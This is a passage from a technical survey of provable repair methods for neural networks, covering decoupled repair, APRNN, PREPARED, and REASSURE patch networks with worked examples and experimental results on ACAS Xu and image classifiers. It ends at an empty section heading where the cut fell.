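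A corner shared by several linear regions enters the linear program once for each region, with that region's Jacobian. Sotoudeh and Thakur describe this as extending each region's affine function to the region's edge. After a region repair, the network's output may still jump at the borders between linear regions, but the values on both sides of every jump inside the specified polytope lie in B.

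### Computing the linear regions

The method needs an exact list of the linear regions before it can set up the program. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021), in *SyReNN*, describe a tool that computes this list for lines and flat polygons in the input space. It starts with the whole polygon and works through the network layer by layer. For every piece found so far, it computes each neuron's sum at the corners. If the sum is positive at some corners and negative at others, the neuron switches along a straight line inside the piece, because the sum is affine there. The tool interpolates along the edges to find where this line enters and leaves, cuts the piece in two along it, and repeats until no neuron switches inside any piece. On the interval from 0.5 to 1.5 in the example, the sum of h₃ is −0.5 at one end and 0.5 at the other, so the tool cuts at the midpoint, x = 1.

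The number of linear regions grows exponentially in the worst case, but Sotoudeh and Thakur found only between 30,769 and 38,965 on each of eight flat slices through the inputs of an ACAS Xu network. Computing them took 10 to 13 seconds per slice. They also mapped the same slices with DeepPoly, which computes guaranteed limits on the outputs instead of exact regions. DeepPoly took more than two minutes on most slices when they divided each slice into 10,000 cells, and its map of the advisories was still imprecise.

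The exact maps also show faults that nobody has written down as a property. On one slice, Sotoudeh and Thakur saw small pockets of strong turns inside areas of weak turns, a band of weak-left advisories behind and to the left of the aircraft, and an asymmetrical boundary between strong left and strong right. They repaired each fault in a separate experiment by specifying the desired advisory for the affected polygons.

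The tool stops at two dimensions because Sotoudeh and Thakur tried higher dimensions and found the overhead too large. Listing a polygon's corners in order also gives its edges, since each edge joins two neighboring corners. A solid with three or more dimensions has faces of several dimensions, and the program must track how they fit together as it cuts. The tool also uses floating-point arithmetic, so the corners it computes can be slightly out of place. Sotoudeh and Thakur suggest checking the result with higher-precision numbers where exactness matters.

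### Ten slices of property 8

To repair N₂,₉, Sotoudeh and Thakur randomly selected ten flat slices that contained violations from property 8's five-dimensional box. The property accepts either clear of conflict or weak left, but a single linear program cannot express that choice. They therefore strengthened the property by requiring, at each key point, whichever of the two advisories scored better in the original network.

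Any network that satisfies the stronger condition at a point also satisfies property 8 there. But choosing an advisory separately at each key point does not guarantee that the property holds throughout a linear region, because the argument from corners to regions needs the same polytope B at every corner. Suppose the scores for clear of conflict, weak left and strong left are 0, 3 and 1 at one corner and 3, 0 and 1 at another. Each corner has an allowed advisory with the lowest score. Halfway between them the scores are 1.5, 1.5 and 1, so the network issues a strong left, which property 8 forbids. The problem can arise only in regions where the original network's scores favor different allowed advisories at different corners. Choosing one advisory for each region and requiring it to score lower than the three forbidden advisories at every corner avoids the problem.

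The proof that no layer but the last has a repair covers only changes that leave every neuron's state unchanged. It also applies only to the strengthened property, whereas property 8 itself allows a different advisory at each point.

No activation function follows the last layer, so changing its weights can't switch any neuron on or off. Both channels compute the same hidden values, and the repaired N₂,₉ can be stored as an ordinary network with new output weights, without a duplicate channel or jumps in its output. The decoupling was needed only for testing the other six layers. Goldberger and colleagues also repaired the output layer, and this repair adds the list of key points, which puts every necessary constraint into the program at the start.

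The repair took 21.2 seconds on a 32-core machine: 1.5 seconds for the linear regions, 1.8 for the Jacobians, 7.0 for the solver and 10.9 for everything else. The last layer has 250 weights. The linear program would have had over 600,000 inequalities, since there were more than 150,000 key points with four competing advisories at each.

The 5,466 counterexamples outside the repair set came from twelve other random slices. The repair corrected 5,176 of them, and the remaining 290 show that N₂,₉ still violates property 8 in the five-dimensional box. The repair introduced no errors on another 5,466 points that the original network had classified correctly, which is a good result for such a large set of constraints. However, Sotoudeh and Thakur apparently drew these points from the same box, and the new output weights affect the advisories for every encounter, including the many that property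 8 does not cover.

A cautious form of fine-tuning did surprisingly well on the same tests. It changed only one layer, penalized large changes, and stopped when accuracy began to fall on a held-out quarter of the points. Applied to either of the last two layers, it corrected all 5,466 further counterexamples within 3 seconds and lost less than 1 percent of the previously correct points. But it raised the number of wrong points among those sampled from the ten slices from 3 to between 10 and 50, depending on the layer. The linear program's advantage here was that it met the specification on the slices themselves; it did not generalize better than fine-tuning.

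### More dimensions, more layers and the doubled network

Covering the full box instead of slices would require far more linear regions. If the number of regions grows as mⁿ for m neurons and n dimensions, a network with 300 neurons has about 90,000 regions on a plane and 2.4 trillion in five dimensions. The number of corners also grows, since even a plain box has 2ⁿ of them. For an image with 784 pixels, listing the key points of a full-dimensional region is infeasible, although lines and planes through the space of images remain manageable.

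The linear program itself can also handle regions with more than two dimensions. Fu and Li ran the method on a three-dimensional region of HCAS, a simplified collision-avoidance system whose networks have three inputs. They used another published method to find the linear regions and a separate library to list the corners. The network had five hidden layers of 25 neurons, and 87 of its linear regions violated the specification. Decoupled repair of the first hidden layer corrected all 87. Even in this small case, listing the corners took 25.3 seconds, while solving the linear program took 0.7 seconds.

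The repair was much less local than the one on N₂,₉. Accuracy on the training data fell from 97.9 to 85.6 percent. When Fu and Li repaired only 20 of the faulty regions, accuracy fell to 83.1 percent, and 8 percent of the correct regions they checked for a mirror-image property became faulty. They ran these tests to show the strengths of their own competing method. Another layer or objective might have given the decoupled network a better result, although they report that the last layer did worse. The drop is still informative, because the linear program minimizes the change in the weights and does not constrain outputs outside the specification.

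The method also does not extend easily to repairing several layers at once. The output then contains products of unknown weights, so the linear program becomes a quadratic program with quadratic constraints, which is generally much harder to solve. Sotoudeh and Thakur suggest either solving this harder problem or repairing different layers in turn with linear programs. Each linear program would take little compute, but the combined change might not be the smallest possible.

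Fu and Li also object that decoupling doubles the number of parameters, however small the repair. A careful implementation could avoid most of this increase, because only the repaired layer differs between the two channels and needs a second copy of its weights. The two computations are identical up to that layer, but from there on the network has to compute everything twice, once for the activation pattern and once for the values.

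The discontinuity is harder to remove. Sotoudeh and Thakur propose future work on converting the decoupled network back into a standard one that still meets the specification. Fu and Li point out that ReLU networks can represent all continuous piecewise linear functions and no others. No ReLU network of any size can therefore equal a repaired network whose output jumps, so a conversion would have to change the outputs near every jump while keeping them inside B.

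## Linear programming that keeps the original architecture

Decoupled repair keeps the activation pattern fixed by storing a second set of weights, so its output can be discontinuous. Tao, Nawas and colleagues (2023), in *Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, get linear constraints from an ordinary network instead. The linear program in their method, APRNN, includes inequalities that stop neurons from switching inside the specified polytope. The repair changes only the network's parameters and keeps its layers and neurons, so the network stays continuous and existing verifiers can check it.

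### Moving the bends out of the polytope

The sum of a first-layer neuron is an affine function of the input. If the sum is at least zero at every vertex of a polytope, it is at least zero throughout the polytope, so the neuron stays on. Likewise, if the sum is negative at every vertex, the neuron stays off. When every first-layer neuron keeps one state, the layer's output is affine on the polytope. The sums in the second layer are then affine too, and the same argument applies layer by layer up to the output. Correct outputs at the vertices are then enough, as they are within a single linear region of a decoupled network.

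APRNN adds these conditions to the linear program as one inequality for each neuron at each vertex. Each neuron must keep the state it has in the original network at a chosen reference point.

The output of the report's one-input network, N(x) = −ReLU(−x) − ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1), must again stay between −0.8 and −0.4 for x from 0.5 to 1.5. The network's graph bends at x = 1, where h₃ turns on. With x = 1.5 as the reference point, h₃ must be on at both ends of the interval, but its sum at x = 0.5 is −0.5. The smallest L₁ change that raises this sum to zero increases the bias of h₃ from −1 to −0.5. This moves the bend to x = 0.5, the edge of the interval, so the output is −x + (x − 0.5) = −0.5 on the whole interval, which is within the allowed range.

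This repair has size 0.5. Raising the same bias by 0.2 would also work, because the output would fall to −0.8 at x = 0.8 and stay there. APRNN cannot return that smaller repair because the graph would still bend inside the interval.

The choice of reference point also affects the repair. If it is x = 0.5, h₃ must stay off up to x = 1.5. The smallest L₁ repair then lowers the weight into h₂ to 0.4, the weight into h₃ to 2/3 and the output bias to −0.2, for a total change of about 1.13. Tao and colleagues give an example with three points on one straight piece of a graph. No straight line meets the requirements at all three, so decoupled repair fails. APRNN succeeds by using separate reference points that put the three points on different pieces.

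### Which weights and biases may change

Each linear program changes the weights and biases of one layer and the biases of every later layer. Biases are only added, so the constraints stay linear no matter how many biases can change. The objective combines the change in these parameters with the change in the outputs at the vertices.

The layers before the chosen one keep their weights, so they must already be affine on the polytope. If they aren't, APRNN first runs preliminary programs, working from the front of the network, to stop neurons from switching inside the polytope. A final program imposes the specification. In one example from Tao and colleagues, a neuron turns on at x = 2, inside the specified interval from 1.5 to 3. Correcting the output only at the two ends of the interval leaves it at 0.532 at x = 2, above the limit of 0.4. A preliminary program changes the neuron's weight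 from 1 to 0.75 and its bias from −2 to −2.25, so that it turns on at x = 3. The final program adjusts the output layer.

APRNN can therefore change the weights of several layers and still run in time polynomial in the number of vertices and the size of the network. It is sound, and it is complete for a single point but not in general, because a repair may require the network to be nonlinear inside the polytope or to use a different combination of neuron states.

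APRNN handles fully connected, convolutional, pooling and residual layers, but the activation function must have straight pieces. Hardswish, for example, is zero below −3, equals its input above 3 and is curved in between, so APRNN pushes every affected neuron's summed input out of the curved part. This can greatly reduce accuracy on other inputs. When Tao and colleagues corrected 100 foggy digits in a small Hardswish network, accuracy on ordinary digits fell by 25.3 percentage points, compared with 1.3 points for a ReLU network of the same size. With GELU, a smooth function common in language models, it fell by 42.2 points. GELU approaches straight lines far from zero but is never exactly straight, so the guarantee presumably holds only up to rounding.

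### The cost of listing vertices

APRNN needs every vertex of the polytope. A box of ACAS Xu inputs has 32 vertices, but a box that lets each pixel of a 784-pixel digit vary independently has 2⁷⁸⁴, or about 10²³⁶. Tao and colleagues let up to 16 pixels vary, which gives 65,536 vertices, and each repair at that size took over three and a half hours.

Other shapes have few vertices even in a space with many dimensions. Tao and colleagues took five foggy images of the digit 8 that a nine-layer classifier got wrong, rotated each to seven angles between −30 and 30 degrees, and required the answer "8" on the whole polytope spanned by each set of seven images. APRNN made the repair in 59 seconds. But each polytope has at most six dimensions and contains only blends of its seven images. An eight rotated by 5 degrees is not such a blend, so the proof does not cover it.

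The repair nevertheless carried over to such images in tests. On the same five digits rotated in steps of one degree, accuracy rose from 35.8 to 99.3 percent, and on other rotated foggy eights it rose from 36.5 to 97.5 percent. Accuracy on the standard test set also rose slightly. However, both rotation tests contain only eights, so they don't measure whether the repaired network now mistakes other foggy digits for eights.

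### Experiments on finite lists and on ACAS Xu

APRNN can also repair a finite list of points by treating each point as a polytope with one vertex. Tao and colleagues compared APRNN with their own faster implementation of decoupled repair on the same 100 foggy digits. Drawdown is the accuracy lost on ordinary digits, in percentage points, and generalization is the accuracy gained on 9,000 other foggy digits.

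| Network | Method | Drawdown | Generalization | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 layers, width 100 | APRNN | 1.28 | 31.53 | 5 s |
| | Decoupled | 2.13 | 23.34 | 187 s |
| 9 layers, width 100 | APRNN | 2.72 | 19.13 | 92 s |
| | Decoupled | 9.55 | 9.18 | 11 s |
| 9 layers, width 200 | APRNN | 1.38 | 24.69 | 372 s |
| | Decoupled | 3.92 | 6.55 | 15 s |

The two methods changed different layers in two of the three networks, so the table does not isolate the effect of the architecture. The gains in drawdown and generalization are still consistent, but decoupled repair was faster on the deeper networks.

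APRNN also corrected the classification of 50 photographs at a time in ResNet152 and VGG19, image classifiers with 60 million and 144 million parameters. Each repair took between 32 and 61 minutes and lowered accuracy by at most 1.33 points. Decoupled repair ran out of memory on both networks.

For N₂,₉, the ACAS Xu network that violates property 8, Tao and colleagues combined that property with properties 1 to 4. They chose 24 small five-dimensional boxes that contained violations, and required the network to satisfy the properties and give a single advisory throughout each box. APRNN took 56 seconds. The repaired network also satisfied the properties on all 169,625 counterexamples they had collected outside the boxes, but violated them on 0.60 percent of 284 million points where the original network had satisfied them.

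A second repair covered all the inputs to which the five properties apply. Tao and colleagues divided these regions into 27,600 simplices, the five-dimensional counterparts of triangles. Requiring the network to be affine on one simplex is a weak constraint, because a five-dimensional simplex has only six vertices and an affine function can take any six values at them. The constraint is stricter across all the simplices, because the network's graph can bend only along the faces between them. APRNN found a solution in 102 seconds. Unlike the decoupled repair of ten flat slices, this repair guarantees property 8 on its entire five-dimensional box.

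Tao and colleagues do not report how this second repair affected the network's other advisories, and the five properties leave the network a lot of freedom. The four other than property 8 restrict only the score for clear of conflict. A network that recommended weak left in every encounter could satisfy all five.

### Unknown weights with guaranteed limits

*Provable Editing of Deep Neural Networks using Parametric Linear Relaxation* (Tao and Thakur, 2024) avoids vertices by using bound propagation, which computes guaranteed lower and upper limits on each neuron, layer by layer, over a whole input region. Verifiers normally do this for a network with known weights. In the paper's method, PREPARED, the new weights and the limits that depend on them are unknowns in a linear program. A solution contains the repaired weights and limits that prove the repaired network satisfies the specification.

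Take a neuron with one input x between two known numbers l and u, an unknown weight w and an unknown bias b. Its sum is z = wx + b. As x goes from l to u, z moves in one direction only, so its largest and smallest values are at the ends. An upper limit U and a lower limit L are therefore valid if

U ≥ wl + b and U ≥ wu + b,

L ≤ wl + b and L ≤ wu + b.

Since l and u are known, these inequalities are linear in the unknowns, and they hold whether w is positive or negative. With several inputs, the program applies the same pair of inequalities to each product of a weight and an input, then adds the results and the bias.

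The neuron outputs y = max(0, z). Its upper limit U′ must be at least max(0, U), which two linear inequalities express exactly: U′ ≥ U and U′ ≥ 0. The lower limit L′ is harder because it must be at most max(0, L). That means L′ ≤ L or L′ ≤ 0, and a linear program cannot express "or". PREPARED sets

L′ = cL, with c a fixed number between 0 and 1.

The lower limit cL is always valid because it is at most L when L is positive and at most 0 when L is negative. It is exact with c = 1 for a neuron that is always on, and with c = 0 for one that is off at some input. The program has to use one value of c for both cases, chosen before the new weights are known.

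Verifiers commonly bound a ReLU from above by a sloping line instead, which requires numerical limits on z. If the weights before the neuron could take any value, z would have no finite limits.

In later layers, the limits on the inputs are also unknown, and multiplying them by unknown weights would make the program nonlinear. PREPARED therefore keeps the later weights fixed and changes only the biases, as one of APRNN's programs does. An output's upper limit is then computed from the upper limits of inputs with positive weights and the lower limits of inputs with negative weights. The layers before the first changed layer stay the same, so ordinary bound propagation can compute l and u for each value entering that layer. If the first changed layer receives the image directly, a box around a 784-pixel image needs 784 pairs of limits instead of 2⁷⁸⁴ vertices.

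### A two-layer example

We can apply PREPARED to the one-input network, with x between 0.5 and 1.5 and the output again restricted to between −0.8 and −0.4. Sensible values for c are 1 for h₂, which is on throughout the interval, and 0 for h₁ and h₃. The output subtracts h₁ and h₂ and adds h₃, so its upper limit uses the lower limits of h₁ and h₂ and the upper limit of h₃. Its lower limit uses the opposite limit of each.

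| | Limits before repair | Limits after repair |
|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 0 to 0 | 0 to 0 |
| h₂ | 0.5 to 1.5 | 0.2 to 0.6 |
| h₃ | 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 0 |
| Output | −1.5 to 0 | −0.8 to −0.4 |

The limits before repair are too wide. The true output stays between −1 and −0.5, but the upper limit is 0 because it combines values that occur at different inputs, h₂ = 0.5 (at x = 0.5) and h₃ = 0.5 (at x = 1.5).

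The allowed output range is 0.4 wide, so the program has to bring the two output limits within 0.4 of each other. The gap between the limits of h₂ is at least its incoming weight, and the gap for h₃ adds to it. The smallest L₁ change lowers the weight into h₂ from 1 to 0.4, the weight into h₃ from 1 to 2/3, and the output bias by 0.2. The new weight into h₃ keeps h₃ off until x = 1.5. The weight changes bring the output limits to −0.6 and −0.2, and the bias change lowers them to −0.8 and −0.4. The total change is about 1.13, and APRNN finds the same repair when it keeps h₃ off.

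### What the relaxation gives up

PREPARED's repair in this example is more than five times as large as the smallest repair, which has size 0.2. It also misses APRNN's repair of size 0.5, which makes the output exactly −0.5 on the whole interval. In APRNN's repaired network, h₂ runs from 0.5 to 1.5 and h₃ from 0 to 1. They rise together, so their changes cancel in the output, but the limits treat them as independent and allow any output from −1.5 to 0.5. The linear program rejects this correct network because the limits are too loose to prove it correct.

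For the same reason, the program may have no solution even when a repair exists. Suppose each weight and bias may change by at most 0.5. With the same values of c, PREPARED's program has no solution, because the weight into h₂ can't be reduced to 0.4. Yet changing one bias by 0.2 would be enough. The choice of c can also force a larger change than necessary. With c = 1 for h₃, the weights into h₂ and h₃ would have to shrink from a total of 2 to at most 0.4, a change of at least 1.6. A solver minimizes the objective exactly, but only over the networks that can be proved correct using these limits.

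In exchange, Tao and Thakur get a program of polynomial size and can handle more activation functions. They bound tanh, which has no straight pieces, above by a flat line and a sloping tangent, and below by two similar lines. Specifications that accept any of several output sets, such as property 8, require yes-or-no variables. These make the program a mixed-integer one, which can take exponential time to solve.

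### Experiments with PREPARED

Tao and Thakur tested the method on 12 of the 15 benchmarks from the 2022 edition of VNN-COMP, an annual competition for neural network verifiers. Two of the others used sigmoids, which their tool did not support, and the tool ran out of memory while computing the limits for the third.

Because no efficient competitor existed, PREPARED was compared with baselines built for the purpose, which repeated an earlier editing method until a verifier accepted the result. One used DL2, which turns a logical constraint into a penalty during training. Another used APRNN on counterexamples that DL2 found. In 423 cases, one violated property had to be repaired within ten minutes. PREPARED repaired all 423, each within 45 seconds, while the DL2 loop repaired 185 and the APRNN loop 117. In 66 further cases, the network had to satisfy all of its listed properties at once, with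 a limit of one hour. PREPARED succeeded in 62, the DL2 loop in 45 and the APRNN loop in 48.

Perfect success on single properties is less impressive than it looks, because any single specification with a nonempty polytope of allowed outputs has a trivial repair. Setting the edited layer's weights to zero and choosing suitable biases makes the network give the same allowed output for every input. PREPARED looks for a small change, so it would normally find something better. But VNN-COMP supplies no data for measuring accuracy, as Tao and Thakur acknowledge, so nobody knows how much of each network's usefulness survived. The 66 cases with several properties are a harder test, because one constant output may not satisfy every property.

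Their experiments on image classifiers do measure accuracy. They edited one network for CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and one for TinyImageNet, which has more classes. For each network, they took 50 foggy images that it misclassified and required it to give the right label to every image that differed from one of these by at most 0.5/255 per pixel for CIFAR10 or 1/255 for TinyImageNet. Two of the comparison methods, SABR and STAPS, train networks for provable robustness. "Proven" is the number of images for which a verifier confirmed the result.

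| Method | CIFAR10: proven | Accuracy | Time | TinyImageNet: proven | Accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 0 of 50 | 79.24% | | 0 of 50 | 28.85% | |
| PREPARED | 50 | 75.25% | 88 s | 50 | 28.16% | 663 s |
| DL2 and verifier | 50 | 73.59% | 4,780 s | 47 | 22.83% | 14,400 s |
| SABR and verifier | 50 | 57.10% | 38 s | 50 | 20.24% | 230 s |
| STAPS and verifier | 50 | 57.38% | 15 s | 50 | 20.84% | 112 s |
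| APRNN | 5 | 78.96% | 20 s | 12 | 28.75% | 417 s |

APRNN preserved accuracy best but failed to meet most of the specification because it couldn't list the vertices of these boxes. PREPARED lost the least accuracy of the methods that met the full specification. On other foggy versions of the TinyImageNet photographs, PREPARED got 149 of 200 correct, while the retraining methods got 190 to 192.

Both classifiers were favorable cases because earlier researchers had trained them with SABR to keep the limits on their outputs tight. A conventionally trained network of the same size would probably have much looser limits, so PREPARED might need to make larger changes or might find no repair.

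Tao and Thakur also used the program to impose physical laws on a network that predicts the flow of rock in the Earth's mantle on a 31 by 31 grid. They edited the trained network so that its predicted flow conserved mass and did not cross the boundary. The specification covered every blend of the training inputs. On the test set, the error in mass conservation fell from 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ to 1.4 × 10⁻¹², equal to that of the reference data, and the boundary error fell from 0.59 to 2.3 × 10⁻⁷. But the network's overall prediction error rose from 0.26 to 0.50 percent. In another experiment, they edited a sentiment classifier based on the language model BERT.

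### Preimages and gradients

Later work has extended these ideas. Ma and colleagues base their fairness repair on bound propagation. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Network Defects by Preimage Synthesis* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) works backward from B, the set of allowed outputs. For a given hidden layer, the preimage of B is the set of hidden values that the remaining layers map into B. The paper's tool, ProRepair, represents this preimage by a box, which it uses to guide the repair.

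In the one-input network, the preimage consists of the hidden values for which h₁ + h₂ − h₃ lies between 0.4 and 0.8. One box inside it has h₁ = 0, h₂ between 0.5 and 0.8, and h₃ between 0 and 0.1. The box gives each hidden neuron its own target range, and the specification holds if every input in the region produces hidden values within these ranges. One can then repair the earlier layer to meet these ranges without considering the output layer again.

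A box loses information just as PREPARED's limits do. APRNN's repair of size 0.5 lets h₂ vary over a range of 1, but no box inside this preimage is wider than 0.4 in any direction. ProRepair also refines the property to make its corrections more precise, presumably by dividing the input region and repairing the parts that fail. Ma, Wang and colleagues report that ProRepair outperformed earlier methods on a range of repair tasks.

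Tao and Thakur (2025), in *Provable Gradient Editing of Deep Neural Networks*, change a network's parameters to enforce hard constraints on its gradients instead of its outputs. The gradient describes how fast an output changes with each input. In a ReLU network with a fixed activation pattern, the gradient is a product of weight matrices, so it is linear in the weights of any one layer. For example, the slope of the one-input network between x = 1 and x = 2 is the weight into h₃ minus the weight into h₂. This linearity probably helps make the problem tractable. They tested their method, ProGrad, on image classifiers, on the language models Llama 3 and Qwen 3, and on a network trained to approximate a known function. For the classifiers and language models, the constraints applied to gradient-based explanations of the network's predictions. For the function-approximating network, they stood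 in for safety rules and physical laws.

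## Patch networks that act on chosen input regions

The methods described so far adjust weights that affect many inputs, so correcting one region also alters outputs elsewhere. Fu and Li's method, REASSURE, leaves the original weights unchanged and adds a small patch network, whose output corrects the violating region and falls to zero a short distance outside it. The repaired network computes f(x) + h(x), where f is the original network and h is the patch. Because the patch consists of ReLU neurons, the sum is an ordinary ReLU network and, unlike a decoupled network, is continuous.

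### A correction for one linear region

REASSURE starts from a counterexample and computes the linear region around it. For each hidden neuron, backpropagation gives the gradient of the neuron's sum with respect to the input. That gradient determines a linear inequality, which holds on the side of a plane where the neuron keeps the state it has at the counterexample. Together, these inequalities define the region. The computation takes one gradient per neuron and does not search the network's other regions.

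Fu and Li illustrate the method with a network that has two inputs between 0 and 1 and computes

f(x) = ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂ − 1) + ReLU(2x₁ − x₂).

The output must stay between 0 and 2. At (0.9, 0.9) the two sums are 1.7 and 0.9, so both neurons are on and the output is 2.6, which is above the limit. The region where both neurons are on is a quadrilateral A, where f(x) = 3x₁ + x₂ − 1. The rest of the unit square already satisfies the specification.

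The correction on A is an affine function p(x) = cx + d. Since f + p is also affine there, it is enough to check the vertices, and a linear program finds the correction whose largest value is smallest:

minimize H subject to −H ≤ p(v) ≤ H and f(v) + p(v) ∈ B for every vertex v of A.

The paper prints the solution as −x₁/2 − x₂/2, but this lowers the output at the vertex (0.2, 0.4) from 0 to −0.3, which is not allowed. A correct solution is p(x) = 1/2 − x₁/2 − x₂.

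| Vertex | Original output | Correction | Repaired output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| (1, 1) | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| (0.5, 1) | 1.5 | −0.75 | 0.75 |
| (0.2, 0.4) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The largest change is 1, at (1, 1). No repair can make it smaller, because the output there is 3 and has to fall to at most 2. Other corrections, such as p(x) = −f(x)/3, have the same largest change. The program limits only the largest change and does not preserve outputs that were already allowed, so the output at (0.5, 1) falls by half even though the specification does not require it.

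### Duality instead of a list of vertices

A region in the space of images has too many vertices to list. Fu and Li instead use linear programming duality, which gives a short algebraic proof that the bound holds.

Suppose A is the set of points with aᵢ·x ≤ bᵢ for every i in a list I, and we want w·x + k ≤ u on all of A. Multiplying each inequality by a number qᵢ ≥ 0 and adding the results gives (Σqᵢaᵢ)·x ≤ Σqᵢbᵢ. If Σqᵢaᵢ = w, then w·x is at most Σqᵢbᵢ on A, so Σqᵢbᵢ + k ≤ u is sufficient. By duality, suitable multipliers exist whenever the bound is true, so the condition is also necessary. Both w and k depend on the unknowns c and d, but the conditions are still linear in c, d and the multipliers together.

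In the example, the repaired output on A is 2.5x₁ − 0.5. Multiplying x₁ ≤ 1 by 2.5 gives 2.5x₁ ≤ 2.5, so the output is at most 2. Adding half of x₁ + 2x₂ ≥ 1 to 2x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0 gives 2.5x₁ ≥ 0.5, so the output is at least 0.

A linear region has at most one inequality per hidden neuron, plus the limits of the input domain. Fu and Li repaired a digit classifier with 784 input pixels and 512 hidden neurons, so each of its linear regions has at most 2,080 inequalities. The same step would work for decoupled repair, because on a fixed linear region the coefficients of the network's output are linear in the weight changes. Sotoudeh and Thakur's method lists vertices, but decoupling does not require listing them.

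### Switching the correction off

Adding p everywhere would change the whole function, and a ReLU network can't simply multiply p by a second function that is 1 on A and 0 elsewhere. REASSURE first builds a ramp for each inequality,

s(z) = ReLU(γz + 1) − ReLU(γz),

which is 1 when z ≥ 0, falls with slope γ as z becomes negative, and is 0 from z = −1/γ downward. It then combines the ramps into a support network:

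g(x) = ReLU(Σ s(bᵢ − aᵢ·x) − |I| + 1),

where |I| is the number of inequalities. Inside A every ramp is 1, so g = 1. If x violates any inequality by 1/γ or more, that ramp is 0, the others add up to at most |I| − 1, and g = 0. The patch is

h(x) = ReLU(p(x) + Kg(x) − K) − ReLU(−p(x) + Kg(x) − K),

with K at least as large as |p| anywhere in the input domain. Where g = 1, this equals ReLU(p) − ReLU(−p), which is p. Where g = 0, neither ReLU turns on and the patch outputs zero. In between, the size of the correction is |p| − K(1 − g), or zero once that becomes negative.

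The slope γ determines how far the patch reaches beyond A. In the example with K = 1 and γ = 10, region A extends left along the top edge of the square (x₂ = 1) to x₁ = 0.5, where the repaired output is 0.75. The patch disappears at x₁ ≈ 0.463, where the output returns to its original value of about 1.46. The output therefore changes almost 20 times as fast as x₁ in this strip, compared with a slope of 1 in the original network. With γ = 100, the strip is a tenth as wide and the graph ten times as steep. A very large γ makes the patch almost perfectly local, but two nearly identical inputs at its edge can then receive quite different outputs, much as they can in a decoupled network.

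Halving the output weight of the first neuron also gives 2.5x₁ − 0.5 on A, as the patch does, and repairs the whole square. But it lowers the output at (0, 1), far from any violation, from 1 to 0.5, while the patch leaves that output at 1.

### Several regions at once

If two violating regions are far apart, REASSURE can add their patches. Neighboring regions share a border, where adding both corrections would change the output too much. For neighbors A₁ and A₂ with corrections p₁ and p₂, REASSURE applies p₁ on both regions and then adds p₂ − p₁ on A₂ alone. The total correction is p₁ on the part of A₁ outside A₂, and p₂ on all of A₂.

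With more regions, patch l applies pₗ − pₗ₋₁ on region l and all later regions. Its support function is the maximum of theirs, which ReLU neurons can compute because max(a, b) = ReLU(a − b) + b. Every patch also has a strip around it that may reach into a neighboring region, so whether one patched region is correct can depend on the side effects of the patch next to it.

### The theorems and their assumptions

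With a single patch, the repaired network is correct on A for every γ, because the support function is exactly 1 there. Fu and Li prove their statements about the rest of the input space only for γ above some threshold, and they leave finding that threshold to future work. In practice, one has to choose a value of γ and check the repaired network with a verifier.

Their theorem on side effects guarantees that, if γ is large enough, linear regions that do not touch A keep exactly the same outputs, and linear regions that touch A and already satisfied the specification still satisfy it. Roughly, the second claim holds because the output in the strip moves from f + p back to f, both of which are allowed, and B is convex.

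This argument works for one output but can fail for several, because the patch shrinks every component of the correction by the same amount rather than by the same proportion. Suppose the specification is 2y₁ ≤ 3y₂, the original outputs next to the border are (0, 0), and the correction there is (3, 2). Both (0, 0) and (3, 2) satisfy the specification. Partway through the strip, the correction has shrunk to (2, 1), which violates it because 4 is greater than 3. A larger γ narrows the strip but does not remove the violation. Specifications that only compare two scores, as in classification, are safe, because subtracting the same amount from the size of both corrections never widens or reverses the gap between them.

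The soundness theorem states that the repaired network satisfies the whole specification, but its proof assumes that every linear region outside the patches was already correct. REASSURE does not search for violating regions, so the user has to find and patch them all. Fu and Li prove that the running time is polynomial in the size of the network and the number of violating regions, but that number can be exponential.

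Minimality holds for a single patch and a large enough γ, but only among repairs that are affine on A. When there are several outputs, a repair that is not affine on A might need a smaller change.

Completeness holds because, for any allowed output y, setting p(x) = y − f(x) makes the repaired network output y throughout A. A correction therefore always exists, and the linear program is needed only to find a small one.

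Some cases support Fu and Li's description of decoupled repair as incomplete. A patch can correct the single neuron ReLU(wx − 1), which decoupled repair can't because the neuron is off at the failing input. But REASSURE can't repair Tao and colleagues' example of three points on one straight piece of a graph, although APRNN can, because REASSURE applies a single affine correction to the whole piece. Decoupled repair is complete for changes to one value layer, and REASSURE for one affine correction per linear region. REASSURE's support network would work for any polytope, so one could cut the piece in three and patch each part, but the published algorithm patches whole linear regions.

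### How the network grows

Each violating region needs its own patch, with roughly as many new weights as the number of inputs times the number of inequalities. Many inequalities are redundant, and a linear program can identify them. In the collision-avoidance network HCAS, an average of 3.28 out of 125 inequalities remained per region, and the average patch had 66 parameters. Patching all 87 violating regions therefore adds about 5,700 parameters to the original 3,000 or so, nearly tripling the network. Decoupling at most doubles the network, so REASSURE adds more parameters than decoupling once there are about 46 regions to patch.

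High-dimensional inputs make the growth much worse. The digit classifier with 512 hidden neurons has about 270,000 parameters, but the patch for a single digit would have about 400,000 before redundant inequalities are removed.

REASSURE can add fewer parameters by starting the patch at a hidden layer. The earlier layers stay unchanged, and the method treats their output, the features, as the input to the patched part of the network. For a modified AlexNet, a photograph classifier with about 60 million parameters, such a patch added 500,000 parameters on average, about a thousandth of what a patch from the input layer would have added. The repaired region is then a polytope of features, and photographs that look quite different can have features inside it. The patch is still local among features, but Fu and Li no longer guarantee locality among images.

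*PRUNE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reuses the construction to make a classifier forget chosen training examples, defined as giving each one a wrong label. To solve fewer linear programs, it groups the examples into clusters and computes one correction at the center of each cluster. It then tests which examples in the cluster the classifier mislabels under that correction. Each of these gets its own support network, and the rest go into another round. The network still grows with every example, because examples that share a correction still need separate support networks.

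When a network was patched to forget 300 handwritten digits, its accuracy on them fell by 98 percentage points and its accuracy on the test set did not change. For 300 CIFAR10 photographs, accuracy fell by 90 points on the photographs and 3 points on the test set. However, networks that Li and colleagues retrained without the examples still classified most of them correctly. A patched network therefore behaves differently from one that never saw the data. The patch guarantees that the network mislabels the examples, not that they no longer influence its weights.

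### No correction outside the patches

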